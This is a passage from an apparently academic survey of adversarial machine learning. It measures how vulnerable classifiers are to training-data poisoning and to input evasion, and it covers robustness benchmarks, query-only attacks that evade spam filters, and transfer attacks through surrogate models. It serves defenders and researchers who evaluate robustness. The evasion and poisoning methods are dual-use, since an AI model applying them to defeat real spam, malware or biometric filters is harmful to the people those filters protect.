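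EPA separates the extremes well but ranks ordinary images poorly. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For a different attack, the correlation was −0.511. The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA images also depends on the poisoning budget. At 1% poison, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of attempts in both groups of dog images. At 0.1%, it succeeded on 26% of attempts in the high-EPA group and 66% in the low-EPA group.

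EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance takes this into account by measuring how far a trained network must move before it gives the desired answer:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w - \eta g) = y_{\text{wrong}}\}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the image with the wrong label attached. For a two-class logistic classifier and an input with squared length 10, the distance is 0.23 if the score for the correct class is 2 and 0.14 if it is 1.

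The weights at the end of that step already mislabel the image, so Xu and colleagues put them into a multiclass version of Lu and colleagues' formula. The result, $\tau$, is a lower bound on the budget needed to reach those weights, but not on the budget needed to mislabel the image, because other weights that mislabel it could require a smaller budget. In the experiments, the average values of $\tau$ were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the attacker's budget of 1%, so $\tau$ served only to rank targets.

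For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest to produce on average with the one that was easiest. The distance and the budget bound each ranked the two correctly for eight classes, and both failed for horses.

Tests on other networks gave mixed results. On a VGG-13 network, also trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 9% of attempts on high-EPA images and 100% on low-EPA images for one of the labels tested. But EPA failed to predict which images were easy to poison on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with a VGG-16 network and a budget of 0.05%. For one wrong label, the success rates were 66% for high EPA, 84% for middling EPA and 25% for low EPA. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, saying that 500 images per class were too few for the network's predictions to settle into a stable pattern. These networks are small by current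 standards, and the failure on the harder task is a reason not to assume that EPA will work on much larger ones.

### What a defender can compute before an attack

A defender can calculate all of these measures without running a poisoning attack, but they need different information.

| Measure | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Sep/SD | A clean linear classifier and labelled clean data |
| Sep/Size | The same, plus the attacker's constraint set |
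| Backdoor learning slope | Clean training data and examples of the expected trigger |
| Ergodic prediction accuracy | Many clean training runs and the input's true label |
| Poisoning distance | A trained network, the input and the wrong label |
| Budget lower bound $\tau$ | The same, plus the clean training data |

The last two take little computation. For one image and all nine wrong labels, Xu and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds to compute the distances and about 30 seconds for the budget bounds, using a single trained network. EPA took 100 training runs, though one set of runs covers every test image. A defender who doesn't know an input's true label can instead use the share of checks that gave the input's most common label. This usually works for images with high scores. Among the top 40%, the most common label was correct 98% of the time. It fails for images that the network consistently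 gets wrong, which look secure by this measure but have a low EPA.

The requirement for clean data is harder to meet. If an attacker has already poisoned the training set, the weights, scores and predictions come from a classifier trained on poisoned data. The poisoning distance needs no training data, so a defender can compute it for a downloaded model. But it then measures how easily further training could change the model's answers, not whether someone has already changed them.

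## How small a change to an input is enough to evade a classifier?

An attacker who cannot reach the training data has to take the classifier as it is and change the input, so the natural measure of exposure to evasion is the size of the smallest change that works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this the minimal adversarial cost. Their attacker has an ideal input $x^A$, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

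$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|$$

The coefficients $a_i$ can differ, because deleting the product's name weakens a sales pitch more than deleting most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest $a(x)$ among inputs that the classifier labels harmless.

Work on images usually replaces the price list with a norm, which measures the length of the change $\delta$. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length, the maximum norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the sum norm adds up the changes to all of them. For the change $(3, -4)$ these are 5, 4 and 7. If $y$ is the correct label of an input $x$, its minimal adversarial cost is

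$$d(x) = \min\{\lVert \delta \rVert : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

An input that the classifier already gets wrong has a cost of 0.

### From one input to an error rate

The adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker may change every input by up to $\epsilon$:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

With 0-1 loss, the maximum loss is 1 exactly when $d(x) \le \epsilon$, so the adversarial risk is the share of inputs that a change of size at most $\epsilon$ can cause the classifier to get wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs with $d(x) > \epsilon$.

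Suppose five test emails have minimal costs of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Without an attack, the classifier gets four of the five right. At a budget of 1, it classifies only the last two correctly, so robust accuracy is 40% and adversarial risk is 60%. At a budget of 2, robust accuracy is 20%. We can calculate robust accuracy at any other budget from these five costs, without running more attacks.

### The formula for a linear classifier

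A linear classifier flags an input as malicious when $w \cdot x > t$. To evade it, the attacker has to lower the score by the gap $w \cdot x - t$. The most that a change of length 1 can move the score is called the dual norm of the weights, $\lVert w \rVert_*$. A change of length $c$ can therefore move the score by at most $c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$, and the best change moves it by exactly that much. So

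$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x - t}{\lVert w \rVert_*}$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the maximum and sum norms are dual to each other. If the attacker can change every feature by up to 1, they can change the score by up to the sum of the absolute weights. If the changes to all features can total at most 1, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

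With weights $(3, 4)$ and threshold 5, the input $(3, 4)$ scores $9 + 16 = 25$, which leaves a gap of 20.

| How the attacker's change is measured | Dual norm of the weights | Minimal cost | Cheapest evading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Maximum norm | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| Sum norm | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

All three evading inputs score exactly 5, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The distances measured for the three attacks are not comparable with each other. The maximum-norm attack has the smallest, but it moves both features by 2.86, which is a Euclidean distance of 4.04, slightly longer than the Euclidean attack's.

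Lowd and Meek showed that when each feature has its own penalty per unit of change, the attacker changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. If the penalty is 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second, the ratios are 3 and 2, so the attacker lowers the first feature by 20/3.

The formula assumes that every point is a possible input. If the features cannot be negative, as with word frequencies, $(3, -1)$ is impossible. The attacker can lower the second feature only to 0, which reduces the score by 16, and must then lower the first by 4/3. The sum-norm cost rises from 5 to about 5.33. When inputs are limited in this way, the formula gives a lower bound on the true cost.

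### Searching for the smallest change

The slope of a neural network's score varies from point to point, so no single formula gives the distance to its boundary. The linear formula still gives a first estimate. For example, suppose a classifier flags a number $x$ when $x^2 > 1$, and the input is 3. The gap is 8 and the slope is 6, so the estimated change is 1.33. This moves the input to 1.67, which is still flagged. Repeating the calculation moves it to 1.13 and then to 1.008, close to the boundary at 1. An image has thousands of features and the search can go in any direction, so it may end at a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest one.

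A fixed-budget attack looks for any successful change no larger than $\epsilon$, so it measures robust accuracy only at that budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change, so it estimates $d(x)$ itself. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, converted a strong fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. The resulting attack estimates the distance to the boundary from the linear formula and searches within that radius. It shrinks the radius towards the smallest change found so far after each success and expands it after each failure.

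The length of any successful change is an upper bound on the length of the smallest one that would work. A weak search therefore overestimates robust accuracy, just as a weak poisoning attack underestimates the damage. This error can be reduced by running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change found for each input. Suppose one attack finds changes of length 1 and 5 for two images, and another finds changes of length 4 and 2. Each attack averages 3, but the smallest changes for the two images have lengths 1 and 2, which average 1.5.

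Scionis and colleagues built attack ensembles from seven methods, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They chose the allocation using 17 models and tested it on 13 others.

An ensemble's score compares it with the entire pool of attacks at full effort. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the pool brings it down to 0 at a budget of 1. Without an attack, the area under the accuracy curve up to that budget would be 0.90. If the pool reduces the area to 0.40 and the ensemble reduces it to 0.45, the ensemble has achieved 0.45 of the pool's 0.50 reduction, for a score of 90%. On the 13 test models, the average score in the Euclidean norm was 98.8% with 4,000 queries per image and 99.6% with 12,000. Even a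 score of 100% would not prove that the attack is optimal, because every attack in the pool might have missed a smaller change. All the attacks in the pool also rely on gradients, so they can't properly test a defence that hides its gradients.

### The standard image benchmark

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy at a single budget. It measures this accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. For CIFAR-10, the usual maximum-norm budget is 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by about 3% of its range. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it is 4/255.

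Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, mostly from RobustBench, on 1,000 images each. At these budgets, the best CIFAR-10 model classified 67.9% of images correctly under their largest ensemble of attacks, and the best ImageNet model classified 54.1% correctly. The errors include images that the models mislabelled even without an attack. The 30 models are a selection, so the leaderboard's top entries may score higher.

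In the maximum norm, for which most of the models were trained, AutoAttack was stronger than the new ensemble on the 13 test models by an average of 0.2 percentage points. In the Euclidean norm, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack's published Euclidean figures may therefore be a few points too high for some models.

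The choice of norm matters much more than the choice between these two strong attacks. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four CIFAR-10 models under the largest ensemble. Each model was trained to resist changes that are small by one particular measure.

| Trained to resist | Sum norm, budget 12 | Euclidean norm, budget 0.5 | Maximum norm, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maximum norm | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
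| Small Euclidean norm | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Small sum norm | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| Few changed values | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The budgets allow very different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. The maximum-norm budget allows an attacker to change all of them by 8/255, which gives a sum norm of about 96, eight times the sum-norm budget of 12. The sum-norm budget allows an attacker to switch 12 values from one extreme to the other, which the maximum-norm budget forbids. A robust accuracy of 67% is therefore hard to interpret without both the norm and the budget.

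### Plotting accuracy against attack strength

A security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. Biggio and colleagues used such curves to choose a spam filter. They compared eight linear filters, one for each pairing of a learning algorithm (an SVM or logistic regression) with a vocabulary size (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words). They trained each filter on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000 to arrive.

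The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in each message. Each word counted only as present or absent, so the best attack was to start with the words that would lower the score most. If a message's gap is 5 and the most useful words have weights of 2, 1.5, 1 and 1, changing three words lowers the score by 4.5 and changing four lowers it by 5.5, so the spammer must change at least four words.

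In an ordinary test without an attack, all eight filters did about equally well. As the spammer changed more words, the filters' performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero at between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, so a designer could choose it without knowing how much effort spammers would make.

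The horizontal axis can also be a count instead of a norm. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint, and counted how many of the two an impostor must fake. At a setting where the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted about 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. One fake was often enough, contrary to the common belief that an impostor must fake both. Real fakes are imperfect, so these percentages may be too high.

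### Reducing the curve to one number

When two curves cross, neither classifier is better at every budget. A common summary is the normalised area under the curve,

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

which Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, call the Robustness Index. It has a simple meaning in terms of minimal costs. It equals the average of $d(x)$, with any cost above $\epsilon_{\max}$ counted as $\epsilon_{\max}$, divided by $\epsilon_{\max}$. The five emails with costs of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 have an average cost of 1.5, so with a maximum budget of 4 their index is 0.375.

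An average can hide large differences. Consider two classifiers with the following accuracies:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Classifier B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under each curve is half the sum of the first and last values, plus all the values in between. For A this is $0.475 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.025 = 2$, and for B it is $0.35 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 2$. Dividing by the maximum budget of 4 gives both an index of 0.5. But A is 20 points better than B at a budget of 1 and 20 points worse at a budget of 3.

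The tie also depends on the maximum budget. With a maximum of 2, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.60. The index effectively treats every budget up to the maximum as equally likely. An owner who expects 90% of attackers to have a budget of 1 and 10% to have a budget of 3 should weight the accuracies by those percentages, which gives 0.74 for A and 0.58 for B.

Real models show similar reversals. Scionis and colleagues scored each model by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. In the maximum norm, the top CIFAR-10 model scored 87.7% and the runner-up 83.8%, but at the standard budget the runner-up had the higher robust accuracy, 67.9% against 66.7%. In the Euclidean norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking as the budget varied.

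The area is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Rajhans and Khawarev measured an index of 0.98 for a phishing detector under one attack and 0.36 under another, because the first attack barely worked on that type of model. More searching can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new defence without running the other 8,000. This doesn't prove that the established defence is better, since a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

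### What if the attacker sees only labels?

All these attacks use the classifier's weights, gradients or scores. A spammer often has much less information, perhaps only an account with the mail provider where they can see which test messages arrive. For this attacker, the number of test messages matters as well as the size of the change. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker who knows one flagged input and one accepted input can find the smallest change that evades the classifier, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

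If a classifier is linear and its features are continuous, an attacker who doesn't know its parameters can still approximate the smallest change that evades it, to any desired accuracy. Suppose the classifier has weights $(3, 4)$ and threshold 5, and the attacker doesn't know these values.

1. The attacker starts from the flagged input $(3, 4)$ and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted input $(0, 0)$. The classifier still flags $(0, 4)$ but accepts $(0, 0)$, so the second feature matters.
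2. A binary search between these two points finds the boundary at $(0, 1.25)$.
3. The attacker lowers the second feature by 1, to $(0, 0.25)$, and then raises the first until the classifier flags the input again. This happens at 4/3, so the first weight must be three quarters of the second.
4. If both features cost the same to change, the second is the better choice. A last binary search from $(3, 4)$ finds that lowering it by 5 is enough.

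Features that are only present or absent make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The attacker can still get close to the minimum number of changes when all changes count equally. The attacker starts from an accepted message, undoes any change from the intended message that turns out to be unnecessary, and replaces two changes with one wherever possible. When neither step works any more, the number of remaining changes is less than twice the minimum.

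Lowd and Meek tested this method on spam filters with more than 250,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker knew only a list of either 23,000 or 1,000 English words. They found that the shorter lists worked almost as well, and concluded that the attack was practical.

Some classifiers resist such a search. If a filter accepts only two possible messages and the attacker knows the one that is less useful to them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. But such a filter would be useless for ordinary mail.

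### Evasion without a map of the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the whole boundary. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that this is unnecessary and extended the result to classifiers whose flagged inputs or accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. For a detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius of a centre, the accepted set is convex because it is a ball. Reconstructing a general convex boundary takes exponentially many queries, but the attacker only needs to find one point beyond it that requires little change to the original input.

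Suppose the set of inputs that the classifier flags is convex and the attacker's cost is a weighted or unweighted sum norm. The inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in a single feature. If the classifier flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags the whole diamond, so evasion costs more than $C$. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs $C$. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum evasion cost, and the attacker can repeat the test with a new $C$.

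Suppose the attacker of the classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ knows that the minimal cost is between 1 and 7. In each round, the attacker tests the four corners at the geometric mean of the current bounds. The classifier flags all four at a cost of 2.65 and again at 4.30, accepts one at 5.49, and flags all four at 4.86. After four rounds, the attacker knows that the minimal cost, which is actually 5, is between 4.86 and 5.49.

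In general, if the cost is initially known to lie between $C^+$ and $C^-$, getting within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the minimum takes

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\eta)} \right\rceil$$

rounds of at most $2D$ queries. With 1,000 features, an initial range of 1 to 1,024 and a target of 10% above the minimum, this is 7 rounds and at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least $D$ queries in the worst case, here 1,000, so the attacker can't do dramatically better.

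If only the accepted set is convex, checking the diamond's corners is not enough, because the diamond can touch the accepted set along an edge. The attacker instead samples points by a random walk through the accepted set and uses them to cut away regions that require larger changes, stopping when it finds a point that requires a small enough change or when almost nothing remains. This takes on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features that is $10^{15}$ queries, which is impractical even though the number grows polynomially.

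The result also depends on how the attacker measures cost:

| Attacker's cost | Flagged set convex | Accepted set convex |
|---|---|---|
| Sum norm, with any prices | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Euclidean norm | Exponential for any fixed accuracy | Polynomial |
| Maximum norm | Exponential for getting within a factor of 2 | Polynomial |

The sum norm is the only one of these costs for which the attacker can always get as close to the minimum as desired with polynomially many queries, whichever set is convex. For the Euclidean norm with a convex flagged set, the lower bound is

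$$\left(\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{(1+\eta)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

An attacker with 100 features to change can need more than $10^{37}$ queries to get within 10% of the minimum, and more than a million to get within a factor of 2, in the worst case over all convex flagged sets. A linear classifier is much easier to attack, because an attacker who has estimated its weights can use the dual-norm formula for any of the three norms. The corner search takes few queries but gives only a rough answer, an evasion within a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$ of the Euclidean minimum, or 10 for 100 features.

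Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and that the classifier stays fixed throughout the search. A real spammer has to write an email with the required features, and may see only some of the filter's decisions. The search also starts from the message the spammer wants to send and repeatedly tests variations on it, which could reveal the attack to the filter's owner before it succeeds.

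## What makes a classifier easy to evade?

The size of the smallest change that evades a linear classifier is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the dual norm of the weights. Other smooth classifiers are almost linear close to an input, and there the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights.

### The slope of the loss

The input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. For a small change $\delta$,

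$$\ell(y, f(x+\delta)) \approx \ell(y, f(x)) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell$$

The attacker wants to make the last term as large as possible with a change no larger than $\epsilon$. By the definition of the dual norm, the best they can do is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell = \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_*$$

so the attacker gains roughly the perturbation size times the dual norm of the input gradient.

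Suppose an image has 10,000 features and the loss has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 in each. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction raises the loss by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10$. If changes of the same size have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically moves by about 0.1. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise and still easy to attack.

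Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested the approximation on small networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. Vulnerability followed the average gradient size almost exactly, whatever the training method. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, and the approximation is less certain at the usual benchmark limit of about 3%.

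Gradient size also depends on the scale of the loss. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the size of the gradient is the norm of the weight vector divided by $1+e^m$, where $m$ is the margin. Doubling the weights and the threshold doesn't change any labels or minimal costs, but it raises a margin of 5 to 10 and makes the gradient 74 times smaller.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues therefore compared gradients only between classifiers from the same learning algorithm. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of five learners, including SVMs, logistic regression and a neural network, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. For all five, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. For one digit, the smallest change that evaded the weakly regularised linear SVM had a Euclidean length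 of 0.45, compared with 1.7 for the strongly regularised one. Gradient size didn't reliably predict which algorithms were more vulnerable, since weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable.

The results were similar for Android malware and for poisoning. In poisoning, the relevant gradient is how quickly the loss on clean validation data changes as the attacker moves a poisoned training point. For digits, the weakly regularised classifiers again had larger gradients, and poisoning damaged them more.

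In a deep network, the gradient depends on how much each layer stretches its input in different directions. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews work that links strong stretching to vulnerability. But it notes that a layer suppresses the gradient when it shrinks its input almost to nothing in some directions, and that restoring the lost gradient makes attacks stronger. A small measured gradient is therefore weaker evidence that a network is safe than a large one is that it is vulnerable.

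### Attacks built on another classifier

An attacker who cannot see the target's gradients can train a substitute on similar data, called a surrogate, and attack that. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. With Euclidean changes, the same approximation gives

$$\text{gain on the target} \approx \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell_{\text{target}} \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. If the target's gradient has length 5 and the budget is 0.2, an attacker with full knowledge raises the loss by 1. A surrogate whose gradient is 60 degrees off achieves 0.5, and one at 90 degrees achieves nothing.

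Demontis and colleagues call this cosine "gradient alignment." It correlated with how well the surrogate attack did relative to a direct attack on the target, and measuring it takes little computation because it doesn't require running an attack. They also measured loss variability, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training set that the target doesn't share.

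Strongly regularised surrogates varied less, and their evasion attacks transferred better on average. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth as much training data as the target and the attacker sent the target no queries. But for poisoning attacks on digit classifiers, the best surrogate was usually about as complex as the target, and good alignment mattered more than low variability.

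*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) supports the evasion result with fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The surrogates most biased toward simple functions produced the most effective transfer attacks.

Evidence conflicts on whether a robust classifier makes a good surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer better from networks trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training). It attributes this to such networks using general features that other networks share. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. But it sampled only ten of 68 defended models, too few to distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.63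 from chance.

The answer may depend on the target model. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the gradients of robust ImageNet models aligned better with those of other robust models than with those of ordinary ones. Robust surrogates made attacks on defended models somewhat more effective, though the best attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence. Robust surrogates also made attacks on ordinary models less effective, which is hard to reconcile with *Defense That Attacks*.

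### Even and uneven weights

Two classifiers can have equally long weight vectors and still differ greatly in which attacks they resist. Weight evenness is how equally a linear classifier spreads its weight over the features. A simple measure of unevenness is the largest absolute weight divided by the sum of all absolute weights. With $d$ features, it ranges from $1/d$, when all weights have the same absolute value, to 1, when only one weight is nonzero. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, uses a sensitivity measure with the same two extremes.

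Take 100 features, a weight vector of length 1, and an input whose score is 1 above the threshold. The linear cost formula gives these minimal costs:

| Weights | Sum norm | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 weights of 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each feature records whether a word is present, the attacker has to change ten words to evade the even classifier but only one to evade the classifier with a single weight. If the features are pixels and the attacker can change all of them, a change of 0.1 per pixel is enough to evade the even classifier, while evading the single-weight classifier takes a change of 1.

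This trade-off holds for every weight vector of length 1. The squared weights add up to 1, and that total is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum-norm cost is 1 divided by the largest absolute weight, and the maximum-norm cost is 1 divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The product of the two costs therefore cannot exceed 1, so if one cost is above 1, the other must be below 1.

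Designers of spam and malware filters can train for even weights, since their attackers prefer to change few features. For images, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) took the opposite approach in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, using the sparsity of natural data to protect a linear classifier against small changes to every pixel. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) bases the choice of regularisation on the kind of attack the designer expects.

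The vulnerability of the random forests that Demontis and colleagues tested depended on the norm in a similar way. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares single features with thresholds. One tree labelled a digit an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer. The Euclidean attack on digits altered nearly every pixel and probably crossed some threshold on every path. The malware attack altered only a few features, and the forests resisted it much better.

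The trade-off is less strict for neural networks. The CIFAR-10 model trained against small maximum-norm changes did badly against sum-norm changes, as the linear case would suggest. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that protecting a network against Euclidean-norm changes also protected it against maximum-norm changes, because the two corresponding measures of its gradient rose and fell together.

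### Do larger inputs make evasion easier?

A neuron with $d$ inputs usually starts training with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the network. An attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$ can then move the neuron's output by about $d \times \epsilon/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With 100 times as many pixels, the same change per pixel has ten times the effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of architecture.

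They then checked whether the effect persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, and trained similar networks at each size. Gradients still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with them. Strong adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it, with some loss of accuracy.

The copied pixels add no information, so the larger image is no harder to classify. A network could average each block of copies back into one pixel and be exactly as robust in the maximum norm as a network for small images. Ordinary training doesn't find that solution, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to the distribution of the data. Neither group thinks that a large number of input dimensions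 is enough to make robustness impossible.

Real high-resolution images contain extra detail instead of copies. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large images to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about 6-fold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels on photographs of food, and more than 20-fold on pictures that the networks had to match to the AI generator that made them.

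Those are squared changes, so the typical change per value fell about 2.4-fold for food and nearly 5-fold for the generators. The number of values rose 39-fold, so the total Euclidean length of the change still grew, roughly 2.6-fold for food and 1.3-fold for the generators. Larger images are therefore easier to attack if the attacker is limited by how visible the change to each pixel may be, and harder if the limit is a fixed Euclidean length. Visibility is the more natural limit for images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks causes the effect.

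In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) collected images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence and counted the directions in which those images effectively vary. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the count was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 directions. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set.

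Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, and the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250. The correlation doesn't establish which causes which. The search for confident images also began from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only a small change to become confident, the resulting images are still mostly noise and vary in almost all directions. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how small the necessary change is.

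### Training data that is too small or too tempting

Training a robust classifier can require more data than training an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 5. A learner gets one positive example and uses it as its weight vector. A new positive input then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

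However, most of each weight is noise. On ordinary inputs the noise in different weights mostly cancels, but an attacker can push every feature against the sign of its weight. The absolute weights add up to about 40,700, so changing each feature by 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier gets more than half of all inputs wrong. If the learner averages four examples, the absolute weights add up to only about 21,500, so the same attack lowers the score by 5,400 and the error rate stays below 0.1%.

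Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of features $d$ so that one example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust learning then needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $\epsilon$ is the most an attacker can change each feature. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

For some data, robustness doesn't require extra training examples. If every feature is either 1 or −1, the classifier can round each input value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Salvatore and colleagues report that one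 later model reaches 71% at the standard limit on perturbation size, which is still far below accuracy on unaltered images.

More training examples may not help if the most useful features are the easiest to alter. Suppose feature A is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, while feature B is 0.01 or −0.01 and matches it 99% of the time. A learner that minimises ordinary error will rely on B. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can make that classifier wrong on every input, whereas a classifier that used A would still be right 90% of the time.

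Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image data are full of features like B, which they call non-robust. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test images well, so the tiny alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

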